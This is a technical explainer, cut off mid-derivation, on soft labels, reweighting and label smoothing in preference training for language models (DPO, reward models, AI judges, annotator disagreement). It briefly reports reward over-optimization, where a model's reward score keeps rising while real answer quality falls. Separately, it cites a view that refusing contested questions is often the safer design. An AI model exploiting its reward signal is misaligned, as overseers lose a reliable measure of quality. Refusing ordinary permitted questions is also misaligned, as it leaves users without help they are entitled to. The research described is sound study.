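# Soft labels and reweighting for preference data in language model alignment

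## How a choice between two answers becomes a training target

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. An annotator, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt and its two marked answers form a *preference pair*. Earlier stages teach the model to continue text and imitate written examples, and preference training then shifts it towards the kind of answer that annotators pick. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expertly written examples.

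A preference label records which answer the annotator chose, but not how sure the annotator was, how far apart the answers were in quality, or whether a second annotator would have agreed. Standard methods assume that every chosen answer is better with probability 1 and that every pair matters equally. A target of 1 is called a *hard label*. A *soft label* replaces it with a number *p* between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 when seven out of ten annotators chose the first answer. Reweighting lets some pairs count more than others. The effect of either change on a model depends on how training uses an ordinary label.

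### From a click to a reward

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a team at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date. One model's summary said he was going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asked what to bring. Another model's summary added that this was his first date, that he was cycling there and that he felt nervous. The project judged summaries by how faithfully they convey the post to a reader who has only the summary. If an annotator picks the second summary on that basis, the data set records only that choice, even though a colleague could reasonably have chosen the shorter one.

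To learn from that mark, researchers assume that each answer has a hidden quality score, its reward *r*. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, ties rewards to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Equivalently, the reward gap equals the log-odds of the preference, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

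A *reward model* is a network that estimates *r*. Developers usually start from a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it to make the recorded choices probable, by minimizing

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, where *y*₍c₎ (written $y_c$ in the formula) is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model scores the nervous cyclist's summary 1 point above its rival, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Only differences count, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

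Repeated hard labels can cause overfitting as early as reward model training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

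The Bradley–Terry assumption also has a limitation that increasing model capacity can't remove. It requires log-odds to add up, so if 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, it implies that 84% prefer A to C. Real annotators' preferences don't have to follow this rule. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that a set of preferences fits the model exactly when the log-odds around every triangle of answers sum to zero. Cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) fail this test, and preferences with a consistent order can fail it too.

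### The KL penalty and the derivation of DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The model being trained is π. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is usually a frozen copy of π from before preference training began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model, and is the average of log(π/$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$) over the answers π generates. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

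The penalty stops the model from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model can score with some accuracy. The OpenAI summarization team tested what happens as the penalty weakens. Under light optimization, people liked the summaries better. With more optimization, human preference fell short of the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. This is called *over-optimization*, when the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or drops.

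RLHF needs a second network and constant sampling from the first. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the preference pairs can replace both. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact about the objective above. For any reward function, the best possible model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

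$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

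Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so they share *Z*(*x*), and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards. The awkward term cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward gap*:

$$h = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right], \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(h)$$

This is the reward-model loss with *h* in place of the reward difference. If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen summary by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, then *h* = 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The model's implied probability that the chosen summary is better is then 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

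On the same Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO takes little compute and is stable, and it spread quickly among developers of open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from the second half of 2025, as models whose training used DPO or a close variant. Lambert also thinks that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that the base model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO's many variants, which is a reasonable starting assumption for the methods that follow.

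### Why a hard label has no finite optimum

Differentiating the DPO loss gives the direction in which one pair pushes the model:

$$-\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(h)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor 1 − σ(*h*) is the *gradient weight*, which sets how strongly the pair affects the update. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are usually identical, so *h* is 0 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. The weight falls to about 0.05 once a pair reaches *h* = 3, and it is about 0.95 for a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, at *h* = −3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this factor could make the language model degenerate.

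Because *h* depends only on a difference, the model can lower the loss even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. The weight also never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss further, from 0.69 at *h* = 0 to 0.13 at *h* = 2, 0.007 at *h* = 5 and 0.00005 at *h* = 10.

With a soft label the picture changes. The natural loss is the average of the losses for the two possible verdicts, with *p* and 1 − *p* as the shares:

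$$L_p = -\,p \log \sigma(h) - (1-p)\log\big(1 - \sigma(h)\big)$$

The gradient weight of the soft-label loss is *p* − σ(*h*), which is zero when the model's implied probability, σ(*h*), equals *p*. This happens at a gap of *h* = 0.85 for *p* = 0.7, 2.2 for *p* = 0.9 and 4.6 for *p* = 0.99. Wills and colleagues state the general result that the gap that minimizes the loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when the preference is certain.

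For a language model, an infinite gap means that the rejected answer has probability zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that this holds for any value of β. The penalty that should keep the model near its reference therefore stops working when the labels look certain, which happens often in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three annotators will all vote for it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a label from a single annotator always looks certain. In classic RLHF, the reward model gives some protection because developers regularize it and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

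Hard labels are still right on average if every vote is kept. If a hundred annotators judge one pair and seventy pick the first answer, the hundred hard labels give the same average loss, and so the same optimum, as one soft label of 0.7. But data sets commonly keep only one label per pair, often the majority vote, so the other thirty votes are usually missing. Long answers almost never appear twice, so the same pair rarely comes up again with a different label. Similar pairs with opposite labels can stand in for the missing votes if the model generalizes across them, but not if it memorizes each pair separately. Developers also stop training long before *h* approaches infinity. The infinite optimum is therefore best read as the direction in which training pushes *h*, and experiments are needed to show how much damage this does.

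### Error, disagreement and near-ties

InstructGPT's trained annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, that rate would correspond to a *p* of about 0.84. But an agreement rate doesn't show why people differed, and there are at least three quite different reasons.

An annotator can mark the worse answer as better by misreading the prompt, missing a false claim or clicking the wrong button. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) model these mistakes by assuming that each true label flips with some probability ε below one half, the *flip rate*, regardless of what the answers contain. This assumption makes proofs easier but is surely too simple, since people make more mistakes on long technical answers than on short plain ones.

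People can also want different things. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the true preference probability as the share of people who would pick the first answer, so the randomness comes from who is asked. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two public data sets. They found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They left out pairs where all the votes were ties or slight preferences. They read samples by hand and traced most of the disagreement to taste and ambiguous prompts. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Some splits were about safety, where one annotator preferred an answer that refused and another preferred one that complied.

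Finally, the two answers may be about equally good. In a human study by Rafailov and colleagues, raters agreed with each other on 65% of judgments when comparing DPO summaries with good PPO summaries, a fairly even contest that DPO won 58% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when one side came from a much worse setting of PPO and won only 17% of the time. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of preference data sets, scores both answers in each pair with an independent reward model. It concludes that some choices may be arbitrary because the two answers are nearly identical, and singles out the HelpSteer data as having this problem.

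Each of these needs a different treatment. If the label is an error, the right target is close to 1 for the other answer, and it is best to find the pair and flip or drop it. If the wrong labels can't be identified, the loss can account for the average rate of flipped labels. Softening the targets is imprecise here because it also weakens the many correct labels. If people disagree, a target of 0.6 describes the population correctly, and flipping or deleting the minority's votes as noise removes real people's views from the data. If the two answers are nearly tied, either label teaches the model little, so giving the pair less weight loses little information.

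The same soft label of 0.5 can describe two interchangeable recipes, or a refusal and a full answer that divide annotators, with strong feelings on both sides. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. A trivial difference can also make *p* nearly 1, as when everyone prefers the answer without the typo. Bradley–Terry cannot represent this last case because it treats a near-certain preference and a large difference in reward as the same thing.

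Majority voting further hides disagreement among annotators. MultiPref's annotators include two experts per pair, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that those two disagree 50.1% of the time. With only two voters, the tie-breaking rule determines the "majority" label whenever they disagree. Reward models trained on majority labels are then too confident. Zhang and colleagues trained one on MultiPref, and it gave its higher-scored answer an average probability of 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, compared with 0.79 on pairs with high agreement. Training on every individual vote lowered these averages to 0.58 and 0.67, which improved calibration on the ties, but the model's reward gaps on divisive pairs were still similar to those on pairs where people agreed.

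The annotator may even have had no preference and produced one only because the form required it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places annotations on a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is put, to responses that reflect no preference at all. There is no established way to tell where a given label falls on that range. Collecting more votes might not help, because a hundred people without a preference can still lean the same way, for instance towards the longer answer.

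### The 2017 precedent

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) already allowed for uncertainty in preference data. They trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. An annotator could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or declare them impossible to compare. A preference became a hard label, while a tie became a target of 0.5 for each clip, which is effectively a soft label. They excluded incomparable pairs from the data set, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero.

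For error they changed the prediction and left the target alone. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator responds uniformly at random, so that the predicted probability of a choice becomes

$$0.9\,\sigma(\Delta r) + 0.05$$

where Δ*r* is the difference in total reward between the clips. Their reason was that under plain Bradley–Terry the chance of a mistake shrinks to nothing as the gap grows, whereas real people keep slipping at some constant rate. In later terms this is a flip rate of 5%.

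Under the ordinary loss, a label that contradicts the reward model by 5 points has a gradient weight of 0.99, nearly the maximum. With the 10% assumption, the weight falls to 0.11, so the method largely treats such a label as a mistake. For a hard label, the optimal Δ*r* is still infinite, because a larger Δ*r* always raises the predicted probability, though never above 0.95. Label smoothing, by contrast, makes the optimum finite by moving the target itself away from 1.

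How much the assumption helped is unknown. Christiano and colleagues wrote that early experiments had favoured it, but it was not among the six parts of their method that they removed or replaced one at a time. They were more definite about ties, which they said still carry significant information in the Atari games as long as they are not too common.

### What a method can change

Later methods have four things to adjust. Three of them fit into one formula for the loss on a single pair:

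$$L = -\,w\,\Big[\,p \log \sigma(h - m) + (1-p)\log\big(1 - \sigma(h - m)\big)\Big]$$

The *target probability* is *p*. The *pair weight* *w* multiplies the whole loss. The *target margin* *m* is how far the chosen answer must lead before the loss treats it as ahead. Standard DPO has *p* = 1, *w* = 1 and *m* = 0. The gradient weight of the general form is *w*(*p* − σ(*h* − *m*)).

At the first training step, where *h* = 0, standard DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. Changing the target to *p* = 0.7 gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the pair pushes in the same direction at two fifths of the strength. Setting *w* = 2 gives 2 × 0.5 = 1. A margin of *m* = 1 gives 1 − σ(−1) = 0.73, about one and a half times the standard push. The differences grow, and change in kind, as *h* moves away from zero:

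| Change to one pair | *h* = −2 | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.85 | *h* = 3 | Best *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard DPO) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | infinite |
| Target *p* = 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| Weight *w* = 2 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.09 | infinite |
| Margin *m* = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | infinite |

Only the soft target gives the pair a finite optimum, at *h* = 0.85. Past that point the gradient weight is negative, and training narrows the gap between the two answers. A larger weight or margin leaves the optimum at infinity but changes how strongly this pair influences training relative to the others. This matters because all the pairs update the same parameters, and their updates can conflict. The margin has the largest proportional effect on pairs the model already orders correctly. At *h* = 3 it more than doubles the standard gradient weight, while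 at *h* = −2 it adds less than a tenth.

The fourth adjustment is *timing*. Standard DPO already does some of this, since each pair's gradient weight shrinks as its gap grows. A schedule also changes *p*, *w* or *m*, or the order of the pairs, during training. (Christiano and colleagues used "label annealing" to mean gradually reducing how often they asked people for new labels, which is a different technique.) The timing of a change can matter as much as its size. A target of 0.7 applied from the first step slows the growth of the gap and stops it at 0.85. If the same target is applied only after hard labels have driven the gap to 3, it reverses part of what the model has learned.

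## Where soft labels come from

Nobody can directly observe the share of a population that would prefer the first answer. Developers estimate it from annotators' votes or ratings, or substitute a number that a model produces, and each source has its own errors.

### Shares of votes

The most direct estimate is the share of annotators who chose the first answer. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), the paper that introduced GDPO, gives this as one way to obtain a soft label. Suppose 70% of the population would prefer answer A. The share among *n* randomly chosen voters is right on average, with a typical error of

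$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 0.26 for three voters, 0.20 for five and 0.05 for a hundred. Three voters can only produce the labels 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. They all agree 37% of the time, which turns the soft label back into a hard one, and their majority picks the less popular answer 22% of the time. With five voters these figures fall to 17% and 16%.

The gradient weight of the soft-label loss, *p* − σ(*h*), is linear in the target *p*, so label errors in opposite directions tend to cancel across many similar pairs. These errors cause more trouble when a method uses the size of the label to measure agreement. If developers always list the majority's answer first, no label can fall below 0.5, and chance makes true ties look like preferences. For a pair that splits the population evenly, the average label is 0.75 with three voters and 0.69 with five.

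Few data sets have many votes per pair. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of 3,217 comparisons of Reddit summaries that averaged 7.6 votes each. Their fourth data set, PersonalLLM, uses ten model-based scores instead of human votes. They also proved that a small panel adds the same amount to every model's measured squared error, so comparisons between models remain fair. If 70% of the population prefers one response, a model that predicts the population perfectly has a measured error of 0.07 with three voters and 0.04 with five.

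### Graded ratings

Some annotators record more than which answer they prefer. Zhang and colleagues describe how MultiPref's annotators mark their preferred answer as slightly or significantly better, while HelpSteer2's annotators rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

Suppose one of four annotators finds answer A significantly better, two find it slightly better, and one finds answer B slightly better. Counting votes gives A a label of 0.75. If "A significantly better" counts as 1, "A slightly better" as 0.75 and "B slightly better" as 0.25, the average is 0.69. If the two "slightly better" grades count as 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the average is 0.65. The ratings alone don't show which conversion is right.

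*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) justifies such averages by assuming that ratings on any scale equal the true preference probability on average, an assumption it calls "wisdom of the crowd". If that holds, a grade is at least as precise as a vote, because a vote has the largest variance possible for a number between 0 and 1 with the same average. When the true probability *p* is 0.7, a single vote has a variance of 0.21.

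The assumption is doubtful when everyone finds A slightly better, because the average rating is then 0.75 even though the whole population prefers A. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead treats the grades as evidence about the reward gap. Its reward model has to match both the direction and the strength of the preference.

### Labels from an AI judge

A language model can also act as the annotator. In statistical terms, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts it, this replaces the human preference probability with an AI proxy. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the procedure they used at Google:

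1. The prompt opens with instructions, which either simply ask which answer is better or set out detailed criteria.
2. A few worked examples may follow, each with its label.
3. Next come the context, the two answers and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=".
4. The judge assigns a log-probability to each possible next token. The researchers read off the values for "1" and "2" and rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1.
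5. They swap the order of the answers, run the judge again and average the two results.

For example, suppose answer A is listed first, and the judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.3 and "2" one of −1.6. The probabilities are 0.74 and 0.20, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a label of 0.79. After the swap, A is listed second, and the judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.9 and "2" one of −0.6, so A's label is 0.57. The final label is the average of the two, 0.68.

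The swap is needed because judges often favour an answer for its position, a tendency that Lee and colleagues found especially in smaller models. Averaging the two scores stops this bias from favouring either answer, but it can also hide a bad judge. A model that gives 0.95 to whichever answer comes first will score the same answer 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, which averages to 0.5, the same score a good judge would give a true tie.

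Lee and colleagues also tried asking the judge for an explanation first, then adding it to the prompt and reading the token probabilities as before. With the best prompt on summaries, their largest judge, PaLM 2 Large, agreed with the human choice 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the small version and 62.7% for the extra-small one. The best results were lower for dialogue, at 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. People agree with each other on 73–77% of the summary comparisons, but the researchers tested the judge only on summaries where the annotator was highly confident, which inflates its agreement rate.

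"RLAIF vs. RLHF" trained a reward model on soft labels from an AI annotator and used it for reinforcement learning. Human evaluators liked the resulting summaries as often as those from a model trained on human labels. In the harmlessness test, they rated 88% of the answers as harmless with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels. These results compare AI and human annotators, so they don't isolate the benefit of soft labels.

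### Why the labels bunch together

An AI judge can return any number between 0 and 1, but on common data sets it mostly returns extreme ones. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* used PaLM 2 Large to relabel the original Reddit summaries and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, and found the labels concentrated between 0.95 and 1. Its appendix shows a second cluster between 0.5 and 0.55, and a longer tail of intermediate labels for Harmless.

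They attribute the pattern to data sets made up mostly of clear-cut pairs. The prompts may also contribute, since the judge was told to reason before choosing for the summaries and Helpful, but not for Harmless. A model that has just written an argument for one answer tends to give that answer nearly all the probability. The average over the two answer orders is then close to 1 if the model picks the same answer both times, and close to 0.5 if it doesn't.

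To spread the labels out, the researchers built pairs whose answers were more evenly matched. They paired the winning answer from each original pair with a new answer from PaLM 2 Large, which gave them about 93,000 pairs of summaries, 44,000 Helpful pairs and 42,000 Harmless pairs. They also took everyday goals, such as seeing a movie, from the Plasma Plan data set and paired human-written plans with generated ones, which added about 60,000 pairs. Many of the new labels fell between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers made two further versions of the plan data, one without any labels of 0.8 or above and one with a larger share of lower-confidence pairs.

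The new pairs make it easier to see what a soft-label method does, but the researchers chose the spread of labels, so it doesn't show how often moderate labels occur in practice. They also compared the judge's choices with people's on 861 pairs of plans from PaLM 2 Large and GPT-3.5, and the two agreed 81.3% of the time. The judge chose PaLM's plans 435 times and people chose them 442 times, so this comparison gives no sign that the judge favoured its own output.

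### Reward models and small models

Developers can compute a soft label by putting the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses through the Bradley–Terry formula. Scoring takes little compute once the model exists, but if the scores are overconfident, the label will be too. Zhang and colleagues found such overconfidence in a reward model trained on majority votes.

The scorer can be very small. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used models with 125 million and 500 million parameters. They usually trained the small model on 30% of the human-labelled pairs and had it label the rest. They express its confidence as

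$$C = 2\big(\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - 0.5\big)$$

where *r*₁ is the higher score. This equals 2*p* − 1, so a tie gives 0, a score difference of 1 gives 0.46 and certainty gives 1. They use *C* as a pair weight and leave the target hard.

### Calibration and the Constitutional AI clamp

Soft labels are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. Among all pairs labelled 0.9, people should choose the first answer 90% of the time. If they choose it only 70% of the time, the labels are overconfident, and the training target for the implicit reward gap is too large.

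Agreement rates don't measure whether soft labels are calibrated. Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to 0 or 1 before comparing it with the human choice, so a label of 0.51 counted the same as one of 0.99. Afzali and colleagues call their confidence score well calibrated, but their formula guarantees only that it lies between 0 and 1. Calibration alone isn't enough, because if the answers appear in random order, a judge that labels every pair 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet its labels give the model no information about which answer is better.

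Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. For each of 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, the researchers showed a language model the conversation, two answers (A and B) and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers rescaled the probabilities the model gave to A and B and used them as targets for training a reward model.

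When the judge answered directly, soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and a check on a separate set of questions supported that. When the judge reasoned step by step first, it usually named the better option in its explanation, so the probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1 and were poorly calibrated. Models trained on these probabilities learned to give more extreme responses.

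The researchers addressed this by clamping the probabilities. A range of 20–80% helped slightly and 40–60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. That clamp changes a label of 0.99 to 0.6, which lowers the reward gap that minimizes the loss from 4.6 to 0.41. The 20–80% range would lower it to 1.39.

The clamp probably didn't make the labels better calibrated. Nearly every label started close to 0 or 1 and so ended at 0.4 or 0.6, which still didn't show which pairs were hard to separate. A label of 0.6 is also too cautious if the judge picks the right response more than 60% of the time, as Lee and colleagues' judges did on harmlessness. The benefit more likely came from smaller reward gaps, which give reinforcement learning less to exploit. The evidence for a benefit is weak, because the researchers reported the improvement as a qualitative impression and gave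 no scores for the different ranges.

They noted that real soft labels would require several chains of reasoning for each pair. Lee and colleagues sampled multiple explanations and averaged the probabilities, but this lowered agreement with people. The result is discouraging, though it doesn't show whether the averaged labels were better calibrated.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

Calibrating a label requires a reference, and researchers disagree about what that reference should be. Some think each pair has a correct answer and dissenting votes are mostly mistakes, while others think the model should learn the split in votes itself.

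Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, defend the second view. They distinguish annotation errors from legitimate variation in human judgment, and they want datasets to preserve that variation for its own sake. In one of their examples, 100 people judged whether a statement that technological advances come in waves implies that electronics advances do too. Eighty-two said yes, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction, depending on how they thought the two terms were related. Using Zhang and colleagues' analysis, they attribute less than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to error alone. They recommend publishing every annotator's label, as HelpSteer2's developers eventually did, and choosing annotators who reflect the target population.

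Afzali and colleagues' results favour filtering. They found that training on only the 30% of pairs where the small model was most confident worked better than training on all the human labels. But they measured success by how often a single reward model scored the trained model's answers above the answers it gave before this training. A single score can't show what people with minority preferences lose, so the experiment can't settle the dispute.

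Some evidence on the other side is also weaker than it looks. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants in Malaysia to judge whether answers were acceptable, with three people rating three answers to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers won majority approval, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if every rating were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The study's individual cases are more persuasive. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent can reasonably answer 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

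How to treat disagreement among annotators depends on the question. It is probably error if they are checking a sum, but probably not if they are judging the tone of a condolence letter. In safety data, some labels are errors that favour a plainly dangerous answer, while others reflect real disagreement about when to refuse. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that error is still hard to distinguish from real disagreement, even when annotators explain their choices.

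### What soft labels do for a classifier

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, tested the information view on classification tasks. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the full distribution of their labels is the correct target. They compared training on that distribution with training on the majority label, using three data sets:

| Data set | Task | Labels per example | Accuracy, hard / soft | KL divergence, hard / soft |
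|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.367 / 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | How polite a text is | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.430 / 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H-Hard | What a photo shows | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.596 / 0.406 |

They kept large pretrained networks frozen and trained only a small classifier on top, repeating each final run with ten random seeds. On all three data sets, soft labels lowered the KL divergence, which measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the annotators' distribution. The abstract gives an average reduction of 32%, but the table's values imply reductions of 32% for the photos, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for POPQUORN, an average of about 20%. The correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and the annotators' uncertainty also rose by an average of 61%. Much of that increase came from ChaosNLI, where the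 correlation rose from a very low 0.13 to 0.28.

The lower divergence partly follows from the training setup, because the soft-label loss minimizes that same quantity. The accuracy gain on ChaosNLI is better evidence because the setup didn't guarantee it, but accuracy on the other two data sets didn't change significantly. Singh and colleagues didn't train chat or preference models, and they say generative models need separate study.

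### Reproducing the split with several reward functions

Even when a soft label is well calibrated, a single reward model turns a 70–30 split into a modest reward gap in favour of the majority's answer, and reinforcement learning then moves the whole language model towards that answer. Halpern and colleagues instead propose learning several weighted reward functions and training a separate language model on each.

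They call the set *pairwise calibrated* if the total weight of the functions that rank answer A above answer B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. In symbols, with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to 1,

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

and the calibration error is the average squared difference between this number and the true share. For the 70–30 pair, a single function that picks the majority's answer has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two functions that disagree, with weights 0.7 and 0.3, have none.

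The same two functions must fit all the other pairs too, so a perfect match may need many more. Halpern and colleagues proved that on the order of 1/ε functions are enough to keep the error at or below ε. The intuition comes from polling, where the vote share among 25 randomly chosen people estimates the true share with an expected squared error of at most 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one by adding one reward model at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, and they readjust all the weights after each addition.

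In tests with Llama 3 8B on the four data sets, two to four reward functions had a lower error than the best possible single function. But that single function has to put all its weight on one answer or the other. A single Bradley–Terry model that outputs 0.7 could also match a 70–30 split, so the advantage over ordinary soft-label training is less clear than the comparison suggests. A stronger reason to use several functions is that each can later be used to train a model with a coherent point of view.

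Halpern and colleagues approximated those models without fine-tuning them. They generated 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and ranked the answers with each reward function, and the rankings differed. Vote shares aren't enough to identify which groups of people disagree, because many different mixtures of preferences produce the same shares. For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the annotators' split.

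## One smoothing rate for every pair

Most preference data sets keep one hard label per pair, with no votes, ratings or judge probabilities to turn into a soft one. A developer who expects mistakes can still assume that a fixed share of the labels, the flip rate ε, is wrong, and adjust the loss on every pair accordingly. Two well-known methods do this. Conservative DPO (cDPO) lowers the target from 1 to 1 − ε, while robust DPO (rDPO) in effect raises it above 1.

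### Conservative DPO

Label smoothing is an older technique for training classifiers. It replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number, which discourages overconfidence. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's developers, applied it to preference pairs in a 2023 note. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-h)$$

This is the soft-label loss with a target of 1 − ε for every pair, though cDPO can also use a separate target for each one. With the shared target, the gradient weight is 1 − ε − σ(*h*), and the optimum is the log-odds of 1 − ε:

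$$h^* = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The optimum is about 2.2 at ε = 0.1, 1.4 at ε = 0.2 and 0.4 at ε = 0.4. For a given ε, it is the same for every pair, whether the choice between the two answers was obvious or close.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive this loss from a model of random flips. If the chosen answer is better with probability σ(*h*), the probability of seeing the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(*h*) + εσ(−*h*), because the label is either correct or a flip of the opposite one. The exact loss under this model is the negative logarithm of that sum. Christiano and colleagues used this exact loss in 2017 with a flip rate of 5%. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the exact one. But the two losses can move in opposite directions. At ε = 0.1, raising *h* from 2.2 to 3 lowers the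 exact loss from 0.20 to 0.15 and raises the cDPO loss from 0.33 to 0.35.

### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that equals the clean DPO loss once it is averaged over random flips. Write *L*₊ for the DPO loss on a pair with the correct label, and *L*₋ for the loss with the label reversed. The new loss multiplies the loss for the recorded label by some number *a*, and adds *b* times the loss for the opposite label. A correct label then costs *aL*₊ + *bL*₋, and a flipped one costs *aL*₋ + *bL*₊. Since flips happen with probability ε, the average cost is

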